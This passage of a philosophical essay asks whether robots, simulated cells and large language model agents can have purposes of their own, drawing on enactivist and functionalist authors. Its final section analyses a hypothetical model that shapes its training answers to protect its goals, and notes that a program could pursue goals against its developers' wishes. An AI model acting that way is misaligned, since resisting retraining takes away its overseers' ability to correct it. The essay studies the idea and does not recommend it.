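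A more versatile robot might develop such a web, but Barandiaran and Rama's account does not establish that it would have purposes. The habits they describe belong to animals, whose nervous systems change physically with use, and they say that the organization of habits is embedded in the living body and contributes to it. Their argument gives good grounds for thinking that an animal's purposes can go beyond survival, but weaker grounds for thinking that something other than an animal could have purposes.

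In a robot, the strength of a connection is usually a number in memory, which stays the same until a program changes it. An unused habit would fade only if somebody wrote a rule to make it fade, which looks like the designer's bounds on the battery again. A defender could reply that human habits fade because of how people evolved, and are no less their own for that. On this view, what matters is whether the robot's activity really sustains the habits now, whoever set up the conditions. Di Paolo and colleagues leave open the underlying question of whether a self-sustaining process wholly independent of living things could generate value at all, and if so, for whom.

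### Requirements for an enactive machine

Froese and Ziemke turned the theory into two design principles for what they call enactive AI. The system must generate its own identity at some level of description, and it must actively regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a limit on its viability. Di Paolo's robots do not meet the first principle, and they meet the second only weakly because the limit comes from outside the robot.

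Froese and Ziemke call self-generated identity the hard problem of enactive AI because it seems to rule out the usual ways of making a robot. An engineer who designs a robot specifies its identity in advance. Artificial evolution has the same problem, since the experimenter must define the individuals before a program can select among them. The alternative is to design an environment in which an agent forms by itself.

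The nearest examples in their survey were simulated cells. In a model by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, a raw material drifts in through a membrane, and the membrane's inner surface helps turn it into building material. Pieces of the membrane continually decay and leave holes, which the building material plugs. If a hole grows too large, the building material can leak out before plugging it. This cell maintains itself but does almost nothing else.

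Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki simulated a similar cell that moves. Its membrane breaks and mends more often on the side facing away from the richer supply of raw material, so the cell creeps towards the supply. It has no sensors and no separate steering mechanism, so its movement comes directly from the process that maintains it. Froese and Ziemke regard it as a minimal model of a system with goals of its own. Yet the cell cannot regulate its movement as a bacterium does. Froese and Ziemke suggested letting it control how fast its membrane loses pieces, because faster loss makes the cell rounder and rounder cells move towards the supply faster. When they wrote in 2009, no one had made a system that met both principles.

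It is also doubtful whether a simulated cell produces itself in the required sense. If its membrane fails, the computer keeps running with different numbers in its memory. Froese and Ziemke treat such models as tools for thinking, and report that enactivists disagree about whether a model of a self-producing system can itself be self-producing. They also allow that agency may depend on materials and energy as much as on organization. If it does, the machine would have to be made of something that decays unless the machine acts, and a better simulation would not be enough.

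## Large language models: agents or imitations of agents?

A large language model is a program that repeatedly adds a likely next word to a text, based on patterns in its training data. To run one as an agent, developers give it a task and connect it to tools such as a web browser. Software then returns the result of each step to the model until the task is complete.

Such an agent can make a plan and try something else when it runs into an obstacle, so it meets Barandiaran and Rama's requirements for goal-directed behaviour much better than the light-seeking robot did. But it is hard to say what the agent is. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) point out in *Transforming Agency* that, for ChatGPT, "the system" could mean the trained weights, a running session, or the wider arrangement of company, hardware and users. The three questions asked about the bacterium have different answers for each.

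### Weights, sessions and companies

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its calculations. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. They start out random. Barandiaran and Almendros illustrate training with the phrase "Elephants don't play". An untrained model might rate "purple" as the most likely next word, but the training text continues with "chess". An algorithm measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and moves on to the next piece of text. Developers then adjust the model further using people's ratings of its answers. The weights therefore do not produce themselves, and the standard for a good weight comes from what people wrote and preferred.

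Training comes closest to self-production when it uses the model's own output. In constitutional AI, the model criticizes and rewrites its answers according to principles that people have written, and developers then train it to produce the rewritten versions. The model's activity helps to make its successor, but its weights would last just as well without that activity. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, observes that people can store, erase and reload an algorithm indefinitely without affecting its performance. Storage alone doesn't distinguish models from organisms, since laboratories also freeze bacteria and revive them years later. But an active bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself, unlike a running model.

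During a session, a language model's weights stay fixed, and the basic model's only record of what it has done is the text so far. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes to himself. Each word the model produces influences the words that follow. If the model has tools, its output can also affect the world outside the text, and the results can influence what it writes next.

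A session can also go wrong. Barandiaran and Almendros write that models never realize their mistakes unless somebody prompts them. This is too strong for "reasoning" models, whose developers build them to check earlier steps. But these models check their steps against a standard set by the task, just as the torpedo steered by a standard set by the navy. If a teacher wanted plausible wrong answers for a multiple-choice test, the same mistake would be a success. The session regulates its interactions with websites and files to finish the task, but it has no needs of its own that finishing would meet.

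The wider arrangement of people and hardware that keeps a model running comes much closer to maintaining itself than the model does. Customers' payments buy electricity and new hardware, engineers repair what breaks, and everything would run down if the payments and repairs stopped. However, this arrangement includes living people, who already had purposes. A company's employees have something to lose if it goes bankrupt, but it doesn't follow that the model does.

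### Could any program do better?

Jaeger thinks no program could be an agent. He defines an agent as something that can set and pursue its own goals, and he traces this ability to self-production. An organism's primary goal is to go on existing, and nobody gave it that goal. A program's instructions, data and target all come from outside it. People set even a language model's very general task of completing phrases by finding correlations in enormous amounts of text. In Jaeger's view, adding more weights would not make the model an agent, because agency depends on how a system is organized.

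Jaeger grants that a program can, up to a point, simulate a system that produces itself, since some formal systems let operations rewrite the program's own rules. But he also objects that computers separate software from hardware. In a cell, enzymes read the genes that specify those same enzymes. The enzymes work only after folding into shape, under conditions that the whole cell maintains and the genetic code does not spell out. So the cell's "software" helps to build the "hardware" that reads it. Engineers keep the two apart so that one computer can run many programs, and no program builds the chip it runs on. Putting the program into a robot doesn't change this, because engineers also have to supply the sensors and motors.

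Jaeger takes the term "needful freedom" from Jonas and uses it for the cell's combination of constant work and partial independence. But the argument comes from theoretical biologists such as Robert Rosen and doesn't rely on inside knowledge, so a reader who doubts that humans can recognize concern in a cell could still accept it.

Jaeger's claims about ability are weaker. He argued that algorithms could not deal with common sense or ambiguity, and that researchers had made very little progress on either. Barandiaran and Almendros report that language models have since passed tests designed to require common sense, and can explain jokes. If he is right about self-production, it matters less for competence than he supposed.

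Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, reach a similar limit by asking what makes something a computation. They describe a logic gate that puts out 5 volts only when both its inputs are at 5 volts. If 5 volts stands for "true", the gate computes AND. If 0 volts stands for "true", the same gate computes OR, because its output is then true whenever at least one input is. Nothing in the gate determines which function it computes, so Bishop and Nasuto conclude that computation is a description that observers apply to physical events. They think computation cannot by itself give a system a stake in anything, but that metabolism can.

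Bishop and Nasuto write mainly about consciousness, but they ground consciousness and value in the same self-maintaining processes. They cite Thompson's *Mind in Life* but not Jonas, so they get Jonas's idea that hunger matters to the hungry body second-hand. They discuss an experiment in which Nasuto and colleagues connected cultured rat neurons to a mobile robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back motor commands. Bishop and Nasuto report no evidence of agency, and infer that living parts are not enough for agency unless the whole system maintains itself. The result fits their theory but supports it only weakly, because they don't say what evidence of agency would have looked like.

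### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros also deny that language models are autonomous agents, but they think this denial leaves the more interesting question unanswered. They use a definition of agency that Barandiaran published with Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde in 2009. Under it, an agent must produce or sustain itself as an individual, generate its own norms, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. They find that a model fails the first two conditions and partly meets the third. A prompt starts it, but the text it writes then guides its later steps, especially when it has tools. They name Jonas only once, in a list of critics of computational theories of mind.

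Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros propose calling a large language model an "interlocutor automaton", or a "library-that-talks". The texts it was trained on carry traces of people's reasons for writing them, such as the order of steps in a recipe. The model's output is therefore "purpose-structured" even if the model has no purpose. Later training keeps the output within bounds that people find sensible. In conversation, the user supplies the missing purpose, much as someone might imagine an absent friend's replies, although the model's replies do appear on the screen.

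Di Paolo's work on language supports a similar description. With Elena Cuffari and Hanne De Jaegher, he developed a theory of people as "linguistic bodies", for whom taking part in language is a further form of self-maintenance. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) applies this theory to chatbots and concludes that they lack linguistic agency, so the human has to do more of the work to keep the exchange going. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the model a larger role, treating meaning as something that user and model produce together, although the model has no intentions of its own.

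These accounts fit a conversation better than an agent that works for hours unattended. No user is there to fill in what is missing, yet the agent's steps are still coherent. On these accounts, that coherence has to come from the task it was set and the traces of purpose in its training.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Machines have no purposes" can mean that present models have none, that no computer program can have any, or that no artefact can. Barandiaran and Almendros defend only the claim about present models. They say that changes to the architecture could bring a model's operations closer to living action.

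Jaeger holds that no program can have purposes, and Bishop and Nasuto hold that computation alone can produce neither consciousness nor a stake in one's own existence. None of them extends this to every artefact. Jaeger expects artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, to come from a biological laboratory. Bishop and Nasuto say it would be dogmatic to exclude artificial consciousness. They also discuss the philosopher Ron Chrisley's point that driving a McLaren is not enough to win a Grand Prix, but a McLaren can still win one. Similarly, a computer might be part of an artefact with purposes even if running a program is never enough to give it them.

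Jonas came closest to denying that any artefact could have purposes of its own. Gefter (2024), in *Enaction for QBists*, quotes a footnote in which Jonas says of metabolism that "there is no analogue in the world of machines". But he was comparing organisms with engines, and the comparison would not cover a machine that had to keep rebuilding itself. Gefter thinks enactivism rules out human-like AI, but adds that its distinction between organic, sensorimotor and linguistic bodies leaves the door open "just a crack".

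*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) is more optimistic, and treats embodiment, participation in language and precariousness as conditions engineers can build. It credits personal AI assistants only with participation in language, and homeostatic agents, which keep internal variables within bounds, only with embodiment and precariousness. On this account, the remaining task is to combine all three in one system. An enactivist would first ask whether the engineered precariousness is real, or only a rule that switches the machine off, as with the robot's battery.

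### Is the bacterium any better off?

Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, reject the assumption behind all these arguments that the bacterium has something the program lacks. They argue that the meaning of a bacterium's swimming towards sugar is in the observer's head, just as critics of AI say the meaning of a program's behaviour is. In their view, physical forces determine what the bacterium does at every moment, as instructions determine what a program does, and neither has a perspective on its own behaviour. They add that an organism doesn't really create all its processes from within, because it didn't create the forces that drive them.

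Botelho and colleagues think a system acquires concerns when it comes to see itself as pursuing goals under constraints. They wrote algorithms that let a program infer from its own behaviour what its goals might be, what its actions require and what each action contributes. In their imagined example, a robot welds panels to car doors and fits the doors to cars. At first it only follows instructions, but it then learns to interpret its behaviour as aiming at finished doors, and a broken welding station becomes bad news. They call this a "cold" concern, meaning that the robot has the information but need not feel anything.

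Their argument from physical forces would also apply to people. They believe that human behaviour also emerges from rule-following mechanisms, yet that people have concerns, so being subject to physical forces cannot be what deprives the bacterium of them. On their account, the bacterium does not recognise its goals, and they make recognition part of the definition. Enactivists deny that a purpose requires recognition, since a newborn baby needs milk without seeing itself as needing it.

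The welding robot also shows why recognition may not be enough. If its programmers had told it to leave every door unfinished, it would have discovered that goal instead. A language model can already describe its goals and explain why an obstacle matters to them, so on this definition it may have cold concerns. That would show that it has a model of itself as an agent, but it would not change where its goals came from.

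The defence of enactive computation accepts more of the enactivists' theory. Joe Dewhurst and Mario Villalobos, one of the critics who accused enactivists of anthropomorphism, argued that a computer can determine its own states in a sense that enactivists should accept. Their example is a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, in which a head reads and writes symbols on a tape. They describe the head and tape as a closed loop in which each changes the other, like a thermostat and the house it heats, whereas people usually describe the tape as input and output.

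Estrada (2018), in *Conscious Enactive Computation*, sympathizes with this aim but finds the loop insufficient, because thermostats and houses don't build themselves. He proposes looking instead at a system's path through its possible states. A path is closed if the system returns to an earlier state, as an organism does when it restores its balance after a disturbance. Many programs also follow closed paths, so Estrada concludes that computers and organisms are on an equal footing. But water that freezes and thaws, one of his own examples, returns to its earlier state without having any interest in doing so. The proposal therefore needs a further condition to distinguish the organism from the water. Enactivists would suggest self-maintenance.

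### The right organization in any material

Functionalists hold that mental states depend on what a system's parts do and how they interact, not on what they are made of. Barandiaran and Almendros explain the appeal of this view with a person who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella. For a functionalist, the inference from forecast to umbrella is what matters, and a language model can make it too. A functionalist could likewise define a goal as whatever guides planning, persists through setbacks and ends after success. By that standard, a language model running as an agent has goals, and there is no further question of whether they are really its own.

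Enactivists reply that this leaves out why success matters to the system. The functionalist can answer that if success matters because the system maintains itself, self-maintenance is also a kind of organization, and another material might have it. Bishop and Nasuto discuss a version of this view from the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai, who argues that a machine's causal organization is real whether or not anyone interprets it. In their logic gate example, the voltages affect one another regardless of what "true" is taken to mean.

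Bishop and Nasuto object that "the right organization" is still an abstract type, and that somebody has to decide which systems belong to it. But "metabolism" is also an abstract type, since bacteria and elephants both have one. They also reply that a system could share an organism's causal organization and still have nothing at stake, because it lacked metabolism. A functionalist who thinks organization is sufficient would deny this.

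They also appeal to a mathematical argument by Rosen and his student Aloisius Louie that the closed organization of a living thing is all-or-nothing, and that adding parts to a mechanism can never produce it. Yet Estrada notes that Matteo Mossio and colleagues expressed such closure in the lambda calculus, a formal language for computation, and saw no obstacle in principle to simulating it. Simulating closure may not be the same as having it, but their result makes it hard to treat the limit on programs as mathematically settled.

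Even if functionalists are right that having purposes does not depend on what a system is made of, present language models do not maintain themselves. A functionalist who credits them with purposes of their own has to argue that having purposes does not require self-maintenance.

### A model that protects its goals

A harder case would be a language model that, during training, reasons without prompting about how its answers will shape later versions of itself, and chooses those answers to protect the goals it believes its developers want.

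A model's behaviour during training can look more like adaptivity than anything in an ordinary session. Once training ends, the weights persist without the model doing anything, but during training each adjustment can weaken a disposition unless the model's behaviour leads the training to strengthen it. A disposition that made the model act in ways that preserved it would help to sustain itself, somewhat as a habit does. Di Paolo and colleagues left open whether a self-sustaining process outside living things could generate value, and such a disposition would be a candidate.

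Such reasoning would not show that the model is concerned for itself. It attributes the goals it protects to its developers, and protecting a goal is different from protecting oneself. A civil servant may work to save a minister's policy without having any personal stake in it. The training texts also contain many examples of people defending their commitments, so a model could produce such reasoning without having anything at stake, just as the frightened robot could retreat without being scared. The evidence would be stronger if a model protected a goal that nobody had given it and, by doing so, kept that goal through further training. Jaeger would still object that the process runs on hardware it did not make, whereas Botelho and colleagues could already call the reasoning a cold concern.

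The same reasoning could also preserve bad goals, even if those goals don't matter to the model. Jaeger argued that algorithms lack real agency and that a general AI is therefore extremely unlikely to escape human control. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a program can pursue a goal against its developers' wishes without having a stake in the result.
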